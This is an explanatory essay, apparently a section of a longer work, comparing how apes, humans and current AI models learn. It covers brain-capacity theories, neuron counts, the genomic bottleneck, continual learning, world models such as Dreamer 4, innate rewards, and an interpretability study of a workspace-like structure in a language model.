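No chimpanzee has ever followed a proof, although chimpanzees and humans had a common ancestor only six or seven million years ago. Some psychologists think this is because evolution gave humans a new mental mechanism, and others think it gave us more of what apes already had. AI researchers have a similar disagreement about machines.

What is true of ape and human brains may not be true of AI. Even if a human brain is an enlarged ape brain, apes may have a way of learning that language models lack, as Sutton's remark about squirrels implies. But comparing apes with people shows how far extra capacity might take one kind of learner.

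### More capacity for everything

The psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) make a detailed case for enlargement in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They propose that genetic changes increased the amount of information the whole brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They argue against what they call silver-bullet theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability such as language, tool use or understanding other minds. Specialists tend to favor the ability they study, and a mechanism for grammar wouldn't explain why people are also better at making tools.

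If so, people should learn faster than other animals even on tasks that don't involve any ability supposedly unique to humans. In one such task, the learner sees three wooden objects and finds a reward under the odd one out.

| Learners | Trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |

The younger children needed about an eleventh as many trials as the chimpanzees. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Monkeys also forget about three times as fast as people, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys. In the game where players turn over cards to find matching pairs, people can keep track of 12 cards, while chimpanzees and macaques manage fewer than four.

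Cantlon and Piantadosi also expect animals to have partial success at whatever people do best. They describe a child and a bonobo who both began learning at three months old to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water, but it had trouble when asked to hand over two foods at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that the bonobo was limited by how many items it could hold in mind, rather than by the lack of a special capacity for grammar.

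Children seem to go through a similar change as they grow. They can typically handle one relation at age one, two at two, three at five and four at eleven. Among children aged three to five, this capacity accounted for 80% of the age-related variation in tests of whether they understood that another person can hold a false belief. An ability that looks like a new social insight may therefore depend on a gradual increase in how much a child can keep in mind.

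### Why ABAB needs four items

An increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Suppose an animal hears the sequence ABAB but can hold only three items in memory. It may remember ABA or BAB, neither of which contains a complete repetition of AB. The animal can memorise what it heard, but it has no evidence of a rule it could apply to CDCD. With room for a fourth item, it could detect the repetition.

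Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that would produce a sequence. For the sequence "abbabbabb", the model can join two b's, put an a in front and repeat the result three times. A learner has found a pattern if the program is shorter than the sequence. For sequences of up to about four or five items, there was generally no shorter program, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise them. For longer sequences, a program could be shorter than the sequence, so learning a rule became more efficient than memorising.

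They also cite a result from computer science. To check that a string consists of some number of A's followed by the same number of B's, a machine has to store how many A's it has read. Three bits of memory give it eight states, so it can tell apart at most eight counts. A machine whose memory grows too slowly as the input gets longer can't recognise this pattern in general, no matter how it is programmed. The result shows that memory can limit which rules a system can follow, but it doesn't divide people from apes, because every brain has a finite memory, and people themselves lose track of sentences with more than about two nested clauses.

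In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon said that Darwin was right about continuity, but that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind". The ABAB example makes this plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because apes can hold four items in memory. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five numerals that flashed briefly on a screen about as well as people could. Perhaps relations take up more capacity than positions do. To test that, researchers would need to measure capacity separately from the reasoning it is supposed to explain, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly.

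The learning data have a similar weakness, because either a general increase in capacity or a better way of learning would make children learn the odd-one-out rule faster. Children also already know words like "different" and have handled toys for years when they start the task. The evidence counts heavily against any theory in which humans differ from apes in only one area, but much less against a general change in how people learn.

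### Counting neurons

The obvious way to measure brain enlargement is to count neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and the paper suggests that the elephant may need them to use its trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most involved in reasoning, had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in the human cortex.

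The method is to dissolve the tissue into an even soup, stain the cell nuclei and count them in small samples. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a whale's brain and compared the results with earlier counts.

| Species | Brain mass in grams | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 billion |
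| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 billion |

Elephants and whales have much heavier brains than people, but people have the most cortical neurons, followed by chimpanzees. Neurons stay closely packed in larger primate brains, whereas in most other mammals they are more spread out in larger brains. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that a typical primate with a cortex as heavy as ours would have about as many cortical neurons as we do. By this measure, the human brain is a very large but otherwise ordinary primate brain.

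Evolution may have needed few changes to make the human brain so large. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which let the brain grow for longer before birth, could account for much of the increase. That would make enlargement a simpler explanation than a set of new mechanisms, each of which would have had to evolve separately.

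But a cell count doesn't measure how the cells connect. Two computers can have the same number of transistors and very different designs. People also have only about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Under the corrected scaling law for language models, 2.5 times as many parameters would cut the error due to limited size by about 27%. Neurons aren't parameters and the law may not apply to brains, but it gives no reason to expect that such an increase would enable an ape to do advanced mathematics.

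### The disputed whales

Whales may still refute the idea that humans are more intelligent because they have more cortical neurons. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cerebral cortex. That is almost twice the human figure obtained by the same method. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain human cognitive superiority, at least over whales.

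They had cut the cortex of ten animals into thin sections and counted the neurons inside small frames under a microscope. They counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each one stood for nearly 190 million others. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such small samples led to large overestimates. When they dissolved the cortex of minke whales instead, they found 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the 12.8 billion that an earlier team had estimated from sections. The two methods gave fairly similar numbers for the other cells, which are much more common than neurons in a whale's cortex and so harder to undersample.

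The lower count seems more likely, though it comes from half the brain of a single whale and supports a hypothesis that some of the researchers had long held. They didn't count the pilot whale's neurons, but predicted about 3 billion from its brain mass and the pattern in related land animals. This prediction could be tested by dissolving a pilot whale's brain and counting its neurons. A count near 37 billion would be strong evidence against the simple size account.

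Even a reliable count of neurons wouldn't show that neurons are equivalent across species. A minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer points for receiving signals than a giraffe's, so a neuron in one species may do less than a neuron in another. People who think size explains intelligence could use this to account for a whale that doesn't fit their view, just as they could use uncertainty about how many parameters equal a synapse to account for a language model that doesn't fit.

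### Differences between people

People differ greatly in what they can learn, even though their brains are similar in size. The blog post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) treats this as a puzzle. If intelligence followed the scaling laws of machine learning, a noticeable improvement would take a much larger brain, but nobody's brain is ten times the size of anyone else's.

Brain size does matter a little. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ (0.24 squared). *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that men's and women's brains differ substantially in size, but their average intelligence differs very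 little or not at all.

But volume may be a poor guide to the number of neurons. The blog post assumed that neuron counts vary less than twofold between people, but *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which cortical counts varied at least twofold, including one that found a range of 10 to 25 billion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, no one is known to have checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. Counting neurons by dissolving the brain can't be done on living people.

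The post considers several possible explanations. A small improvement in prediction might make many more tasks possible, so that people with similar brains end up with very different abilities. Or the differences between people might be small, and look large only because tests leave out what everyone can do. The post also suggests that harmful mutations make neural signals noisier, which would hurt long chains of thought most. Someone who gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to 36%.

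The architectural explanation for differences in intelligence between people is that their brains are wired slightly differently, and some wirings learn better. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* considers this unlikely, because IQ seems to depend on many small genetic effects that add up, whereas a change of architecture should produce a jump. Small differences in fine connections might still add up smoothly, though. A commenter on the LessWrong version suggested instead that genes influence what people enjoy. A child who loves mathematics will think about it at the dinner table and so get far more practice than a sibling with the same brain size.

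None of this refutes Cantlon and Piantadosi, who explicitly make no claim about differences within a species. But these differences show that a large gap in ability can arise without extra neurons and, as with Sutskever's two students, without a different design.

### What a bigger ape might still lack

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that animals perceive relations but only humans can reason about them independently of how things look. For example, people can see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, though the two pairs look nothing alike. Pigeons and baboons can learn to match one display of identical pictures with another, and one display of different pictures with another, which seems to require a grasp of "same" and "different". But they do much worse when each display contains only a few pictures. Penn and colleagues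 conclude that the animals respond to how varied a display looks overall, whereas people use a yes-or-no concept of sameness. If that is right, the animals' partial success is not a lesser form of the human ability.

Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that crows have matched relations, as have chimpanzees who first learned tokens for "same" and "different". They think a token makes a relation easier to hold in mind. On Penn and colleagues' view, the token may instead let the chimpanzee match two objects without reasoning about relations. Both explanations fit the results. A better test would reduce the memory load without tokens, for example by keeping everything in view and allowing unlimited time. If apes still needed tokens, memory would be less likely to be the obstacle.

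Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed in *Symbols and Mental Programs* (2022) that humans have internal languages that build complex ideas out of simple symbols, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which people and baboons looked for the odd shape among six four-sided figures. People found it much more easily when the other five were squares than when they were irregular. This was true of French adults, preschoolers, and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling. Baboons that had learned the task with other pictures did no better when the shapes were regular. A standard image-recognition network predicted the baboons' mistakes well, but to predict people's mistakes, the researchers had to add properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

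This is harder for the capacity account to explain, because a square has four corners, just like an irregular quadrilateral. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that noticing a square's regularity requires comparing four sides at once, which takes capacity that baboons lack. They say it is still unclear whether memory or some underlying competence limits other species here. Chimpanzees would be a more informative comparison than baboons, since they are more closely related to us and have at least twice as many cortical neurons.

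The strongest evidence for a specific difference comes from comparing young children with apes. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On tests of learning from others, communicating and reading intentions, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. A general increase in capacity should have raised the children's scores on both kinds of test.

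The comparison is weakened because the apes had to learn from and communicate with humans, while the children dealt with their own species. Cantlon and Piantadosi also argue that social learning is more demanding than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. They accept that humans may be born with a stronger interest in other people, but they think it mainly changes how often a child encounters useful examples. That interest can't be enough on its own, because apes who grow up surrounded by human teaching still don't learn what a child does. But Herrmann's results suggest the interest appears before any general advantage on physical problems, and it could help produce that advantage later.

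### How much of it belongs to one brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich reads Herrmann's results as a clue that people are above all good at learning from one another. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that much of what makes humans look intelligent has built up over generations, often without anyone understanding why it works. In 1861, for example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were starving in the Australian interior. They lived partly on nardoo, a fern the local Yandruwandha people ate safely, but they didn't prepare it in the way that removes its harmful effects. Both died, while a companion whom the Yandruwandha took in survived. Burke and Wills had brains of ordinary human size, but they didn't work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over centuries.

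Some abilities that seem innate are cultural. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã adults could exactly match the number of objects in a row while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember the number. This suggests that number words help people remember exact quantities, which fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's claim that symbols let any brain do more with the capacity it has.

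Henrich's argument is a reason not to credit the individual brain with everything an educated adult can do. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that live among people don't absorb it. Something about human learners must have changed, either before culture developed or alongside it, as each made the other more useful. The cultural evidence doesn't show whether that change was extra memory, an interest in other people or a better learning rule.

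### Can evolution count as pretraining?

Culture passes knowledge on through speech, example and books, but evolution has to fit whatever it passes on into a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each one carries at most two bits:

$$\frac{3\times10^{9}\times 2}{8} = 750\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes would be right if each letter took a whole byte. Either way, the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A list giving the target of each of 100 trillion connections would take

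$$10^{14}\times 36 = 3.6\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 450 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome.

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to supply rules for growing them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The tiny worm *C. elegans* doesn't face it, because its genome could list the about 7,000 connections of its 302 neurons thousands of times over.

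Wiring rules can be compact. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and one byte for each pair of types sets how likely the first is to connect to the second. The million pairs take up one megabyte, whether the brain has a thousand neurons or a hundred billion. Such rules couldn't store specific facts about the world, but they could make neighbouring cells in the visual system respond to neighbouring points in a scene. This is a useful prior because neighbouring points often belong to the same solid object.

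Zador and colleagues later showed in *Encoding Innate Ability through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024) how much can pass through this bottleneck. They gave each unit in a neural network a short label and trained a much smaller network to work out the strength of every connection from the labels of the two units it joined. The small network took up at least hundreds of times less space, yet the large network it produced could sometimes classify images almost as well as a fully trained one before seeing any examples itself. On harder problems, the compressed version also helped the network learn new tasks. The evidence comes from artificial networks and fairly simple images, but it shows that a small description can give a network a strong head start.

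A learning rule takes even less room. The code that defines and trains a basic language model fits in a few hundred lines. So Patel's comparison of the genome with a model's parameters doesn't rule out a large contribution from evolution. The genome is more like the training code plus a rough starting state. It can also encode rewards, such as a liking for sweet tastes, that guide learning throughout life without specifying in advance what the learner will find.

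Evolution is therefore more like engineers trying out architectures, learning rules and starting states over many projects than like literal pretraining. Dupoux and colleagues also use it this way in their outer loop. Pretraining stores its results directly in the parameters, whereas evolution passes on only what fits in the genome, and each child has to learn the rest again. This makes the inherited-knowledge explanation harder to separate from the architectural one, because a broad prior supplied by evolution is likely to take the form of wiring or a learning rule.

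The bottleneck is even narrower for whatever sets humans apart from chimpanzees. Researchers who compared the two genomes in 2005 found about 35 million single-letter differences. Roughly half of these would have arisen in the human lineage, and most probably have no effect. Chimpanzees also inherited whatever knowledge of objects, space and movement our ancestors evolved before the split. That inheritance may help explain why people learn to drive from less experience than a machine, but it can't explain why people learn algebra and chimpanzees don't.

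## What does the brain have that current models lack?

People who think current models lack something important often name the same abilities. Hassabis listed continual learning, long-term memory and planning among the gaps in today's systems, and thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough to reach human-level AI (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

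Byrnes also lists continual learning and planning, and adds that circuits in the cerebral cortex look nothing like transformer layers and that the brain doesn't learn by what he calls "true" imitation. Pretraining directly adjusts a model to produce the word a person wrote next, but hearing a word doesn't directly train a child to say it. She has to want to say it and keep trying until it sounds right.

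A difference like this supports the architectural explanation only if larger models of the same kind would still lack the ability, and if the ability matters for learning. The best evidence that it matters comes from adding it to a machine and testing whether the machine learns better.

### Learning without forgetting

People can learn Spanish without forgetting how to ride a bicycle, but neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

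It happens because the same parameters serve many skills. Each step of training moves the parameters a small distance η in the direction that most reduces the loss on the new material. The loss on the old material then changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where g_old and g_new list how much each loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. If the old and new skills need the same parameters to move in opposite directions, the product is negative and the old loss goes up. Pretraining mostly avoids this by mixing all kinds of text together, so that no skill goes long without practice.

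The brain may do something similar. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes them with older knowledge. After surgery in 1953 removed most of his hippocampus on both sides, Henry Molaison could hold a conversation and remember his youth but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. A released language model has a similar problem because its parameters are fixed.

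Engineers can copy the replay by mixing old data into new training, but this takes more computation each time. Two recent methods avoid this in different ways. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, of which any input uses only a few, and updated only the slots that were unusually active for the new facts. Learning those facts lowered the model's score on a set of older questions by 11%. When they updated all the parameters of an ordinary model instead, the score fell by 89%.

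In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues kept the transformer and changed only the training. One copy of the model has a worked example in its prompt, while a second copy attempts the task without it. Training then adjusts the second copy so that the probabilities it gives to each token of its own attempt move closer to the first copy's. In effect, the method turns what a model can learn from its prompt into a lasting change in its parameters. The model forgot much less than with ordinary training on examples and could learn several skills one after another. The method worked better on larger models, which learn more from their prompts.

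The second result weakens the case that continual learning needs a new architecture, and the benefit of size fits the quantitative explanation. But learning a few skills in a row is very different from learning over decades, and someone still has to choose the examples and run the training. Developers also have practical reasons to keep parameters fixed, since they test a model before release and then serve the same version to millions of people. So commercial models' failure to learn from use is only weak evidence that they can't.

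### Planning with a world model

People can often foresee what an action will do without trying it. LeCun believes that machines need the same ability, in the form of a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Kahn reported that he has founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build such models from video. LeCun's version doesn't try to predict every pixel, because much of a scene, such as the movement of leaves, is both unpredictable and unimportant. It predicts a more abstract summary of the scene. To plan, it looks for the actions a_1 to a_T that minimise

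$$d\big(P(s, a_1,\dots,a_T),\, g\big)$$

where s is a summary of the present scene, P predicts the summary that the actions would lead to, g is a summary of the goal and d measures how far apart the two are.

LeCun's former team at Meta tested this approach in 2025. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given a picture of the goal, the network could control robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. The tasks were short, but 62 hours is a small amount of robot data.

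In reinforcement learning, language models usually attempt a task without first predicting the result. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion with Byrnes suggested that this is because running a program takes less computation and is more accurate than having a large network predict what it would do. World models therefore have little to offer for coding, but they should help most where real attempts are slow or dangerous, as in driving.

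Language models may also already contain some kind of world model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite a model trained only on chess games written as text, in which researchers found a representation of the board and an estimate of the players' skill. A chessboard is far simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen, but the result shows that a system trained on text can learn more than patterns of words.

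The most detailed test of planning by imagination is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to get one, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. Dreamer 4 never touched the game while it was learning. It had only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, and it learned from them in three stages:

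- First it learned to predict each new frame of video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
- Then it learned to predict what the players would do and which events would earn a reward.
- Finally it practised inside its own predictions. It chose actions, generated the frames that would follow, estimated the rewards and changed its choices to earn more.

In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, 29% of the time and got a diamond in 0.7% of games. An agent that started from a general vision and language model and imitated the same players made the pickaxe 11% of the time. OpenAI's earlier agent learned from about 100 times as much video but rarely got beyond making sticks. Imagined practice helped more on the harder steps, and Dreamer 4 also reached them faster with it.

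Dreamer 4 learned mostly from video of people playing a game. When Hafner and colleagues included the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model's predictions of what an action would do still got 85% of the benefit of having actions for all the hours by one measure of image quality, and all of the benefit by another. It could also predict the effects of actions fairly well in parts of the game where its training data included video but no actions. This resembles how an infant watches for months before doing much, and it suggests that a learner can manage with little experience of acting if it has seen a lot.

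But seven diamonds in a thousand games is far below what an experienced player manages. The world model used only the previous 9.6 seconds as context, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed. It also predicted the future frame by frame. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that people plan in larger units, such as "get to the airport", and skip the individual steps. Language models may have an advantage in this kind of planning, because a short phrase can stand for an hour of activity.

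Dreamer 4 is a transformer with 2 billion parameters. An updated edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares Dreamer 4's training to that of a language model, which also learns from a large body of recorded data before practising on material it generates. But in a language model, one network both predicts the text and chooses what to write. So at least one useful kind of world model requires different data and a different way of practising, but not a new basic architecture.

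### Rewards that evolution chose

Dreamer 4 also needed people to tell it what was worth doing. Hafner and colleagues set γ, the discount on later rewards, at 0.997. A reward therefore loses half its weight every 231 steps, or about 12 seconds of play. A diamond 24,000 steps away would count for

$$0.997^{24000}\approx 5\times10^{-32}$$

of its full value, which is practically nothing. The researchers got round this by rewarding 20 smaller tasks, such as collecting wood, and by giving the agent a fixed sequence of these tasks that led to a diamond.

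A child's most important goals can be years away, and nobody gives her a list of steps for reaching them. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, argued on Patel's podcast in late 2025 that evolution supplies something like that list. He thinks AI researchers have paid too much attention to wiring and learning rules and too little to what the brain learns to predict or achieve. Evolution could have built in many rewards and training signals that switch on at different ages. A baby's interest in faces, for instance, would give her plenty of practice at reading expressions when she needs it.

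Byrnes has a more specific version, which divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. It starts with almost no knowledge of the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds innate circuits for things like hunger, pain and social feelings, and sends the signals that the learning part uses to evaluate what is good or bad.

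This division alone doesn't explain how a sentence can trigger an innate reaction, since a simple innate circuit can't interpret language. Byrnes proposes that part of the learning system constantly predicts what the steering system is about to do. Suppose an innate circuit triggers fear in response to small, dark, scuttling shapes. The learning system comes to predict that fear from whatever usually precedes it. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger fear.

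Consistent with this account, a 2023 atlas of human brain cells found an especially large variety of neuron types in evolutionarily old regions such as the brainstem. Innate circuits with many separate jobs would plausibly need that variety, whereas a general learning system could repeat a few types many times. But cells can differ for many other reasons, including the control of breathing and heartbeat, so the atlas doesn't establish that the cortex starts out nearly blank.

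Engineers have tried only very simple innate rewards. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave an agent extra reward for reaching screens that it couldn't yet predict well. This form of curiosity let it beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so far apart that earlier agents had often scored almost nothing. But in a related experiment, agents that sought surprise got stuck in front of a television showing random pictures, because they could never learn to predict the pictures. Children get bored with static, so their curiosity must be more selective.

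If Marblestone is right, better rewards could make a machine learn faster with the same wiring and the same number of parameters. That would be a difference in design. It would also support the inherited-knowledge explanation, because the brain's rewards would have come from evolution. Nobody has tested the idea properly, because nobody has a full list of those rewards to copy.

### Is the cortex one learning system?

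Byrnes's account depends on the cortex being a fairly uniform learner whose function is determined by the inputs it receives. The classic evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, many cells in the auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and they formed a similar map.

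The ferrets could also use these signals to see. In 2000 the team reported on ferrets with this rewiring in only one half of the brain. The researchers trained them to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light, showing the light only to the normal half. When the light was later shown to the rewired half, the ferrets responded as if they had seen a light rather than heard a sound.

This is good evidence that experience shapes much of what a sensory area does. Similarly, the visual cortex of people born blind can take on the reading of Braille. However, the ferrets' rewired maps were less orderly than normal ones, their vision was less sharp, and the surgery had to take place very early in life. Vision and hearing may also need similar processing, so we can learn little from these experiments about areas that handle planning or reasoning. Those areas also differ in their cells. In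 monkeys, a typical large neuron at the front of the brain has many times more connection points than one in the first visual area.

Gwern and Byrnes both believe that one learning procedure can produce many abilities, and a uniform cortex would make that more plausible. It wouldn't show whether transformers already have an equally good procedure. It also can't explain by itself why people learn algebra, because ferrets have the same kind of cortex and can't learn it.

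### Separate networks for language and hard problems

An adult brain is clearly specialised, whatever it was like at birth. In a 2013 study, Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing easy and hard versions of seven tasks, such as arithmetic and remembering locations. The same patches at the front and top of the brain generally worked harder on the hard versions, whatever the task. Duncan had named these patches the multiple-demand network. The brain's language areas, by contrast, respond strongly to sentences in any language a person knows but hardly at all to sums or music.

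Brain damage shows that the separation between language and reasoning matters. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, with Duncan, Fedorenko and a colleague, found that damage to the multiple-demand network predicted how much reasoning ability patients had lost, as measured by the kind of puzzles psychologists use to test g, but damage to the language areas didn't. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men who had lost most of their grammar. The men couldn't reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they knew that 59 − 13 is different from 13 − 59 and could work out sums with brackets.

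In people, skill with language is distinct from reasoning, so a machine could in principle be fluent without being able to think. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues made this argument about language models in 2024. They concluded that models had largely mastered the rules of language but were much less reliable at using it to reason, and suggested that human-like models might need separate parts for language and reasoning.

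Yet where reasoning happens in the brain doesn't determine what kind of data can teach reasoning. People learn long division partly from spoken explanations, even if they later do it outside their language areas. Written text also contains proofs, plans and programs, and learning how proofs work helps a model predict the next line of one. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to argue that training mainly on text produces only fluency, although developers also add a great deal of reinforcement learning.

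Training may even produce some of the same separation. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tested language models with the method Fedorenko uses to find language areas in people. They found a small group of units that responded much more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Switching off those units badly damaged the models' language, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. The team also looked for units specialised for reasoning and found them in only some models.

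### Does a model that predicts the brain work like one?

Other researchers compare a model's internal activity with a brain's directly. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this for 43 language models in 2021. They gave each model the same sentences that people had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity, and computed a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(y,\, Wh)}{c}$$

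- h is the model's activity for a sentence, as a list of numbers.
- W is a set of weights that turns this activity into a prediction of brain activity. The researchers fit it on some sentences and test it on others.
- y is the brain activity they recorded.
- c is the best correlation they could expect, given how noisy the recordings are.

The best transformers scored close to 1 on some sets of brain recordings and much lower on another. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict the recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language areas are also built to predict.

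But two systems can respond to the same features of their input without working in the same way. A long sentence, for example, may produce more activity in both a brain and a model simply because it is long. Similarly, the readings of a mercury thermometer and an electronic one predict each other almost perfectly, even though the two measure temperature by different mechanisms.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is a serious problem. In one popular set of brain scans, neighbouring sentences came from the same passage and produced similar scans. When researchers split these sentences at random between fitting and testing, a crude predictor based only on how close together the sentences were did better than the language models. Even after the team fixed this, sentence length and position explained all of an untrained model's success. Those two features and the meanings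 of individual words explained most of a trained model's success.

Stronger evidence comes from using a model to control brain activity. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose new sentences that should excite or quieten people's language areas. The sentences had those effects in people whose scans the team hadn't used to build the predictor. The model had evidently captured something about what those areas respond to, but it could arrive at the same responses by a different mechanism. Even a perfect match in the language areas would not explain the multiple-demand network.

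### A workspace that nobody designed

Researchers can study how a model reasons by changing its internal activity and observing the effects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used this method, mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to test an idea from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work happens outside awareness, in separate specialised systems. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where every system can use it and the person can talk about it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, locate the human workspace mainly in long-range neurons at the front, top and sides of the brain.

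Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activity that would make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where h_ℓ,t is the model's activity at layer ℓ and position t in a text, and h_final,t' is its activity in the last layer at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging it over a thousand texts picks out what the model is generally ready to say, rather than what it happens to say in one text. Each word in the model's vocabulary then has its own pattern of activity, and the researchers call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space.

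The model uses the J-space to work out answers as well as to prepare speech. When it was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions with a similar hidden step, replacing the J-space part of the intermediate idea changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, though that part made up only about 10–15% of the activity representing the idea. Replacing all the rest worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

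More routine abilities didn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

When the researchers suppressed the J-space more broadly, the model could still judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions, but its ability to combine several facts without writing out the steps fell almost to zero. Anthropic's claim that the model had "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too strong, because it still did fairly well on mathematics problems when it could write out the steps. The loss is almost the reverse of that in Varley's patients, who could reason without grammar. It also suggests a difference from people, since the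 workspace the researchers found in the model consists of words, and those patients evidently didn't need words to do arithmetic.

A transformer has no separate part for a workspace, and nobody trained the model to form one. Gurnee and colleagues found one even in the version that had only been through pretraining, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. A model can therefore develop a feature of the brain's organisation during training that wasn't designed into its architecture. This weakens any argument that relies on listing the brain parts missing from a diagram of the transformer.

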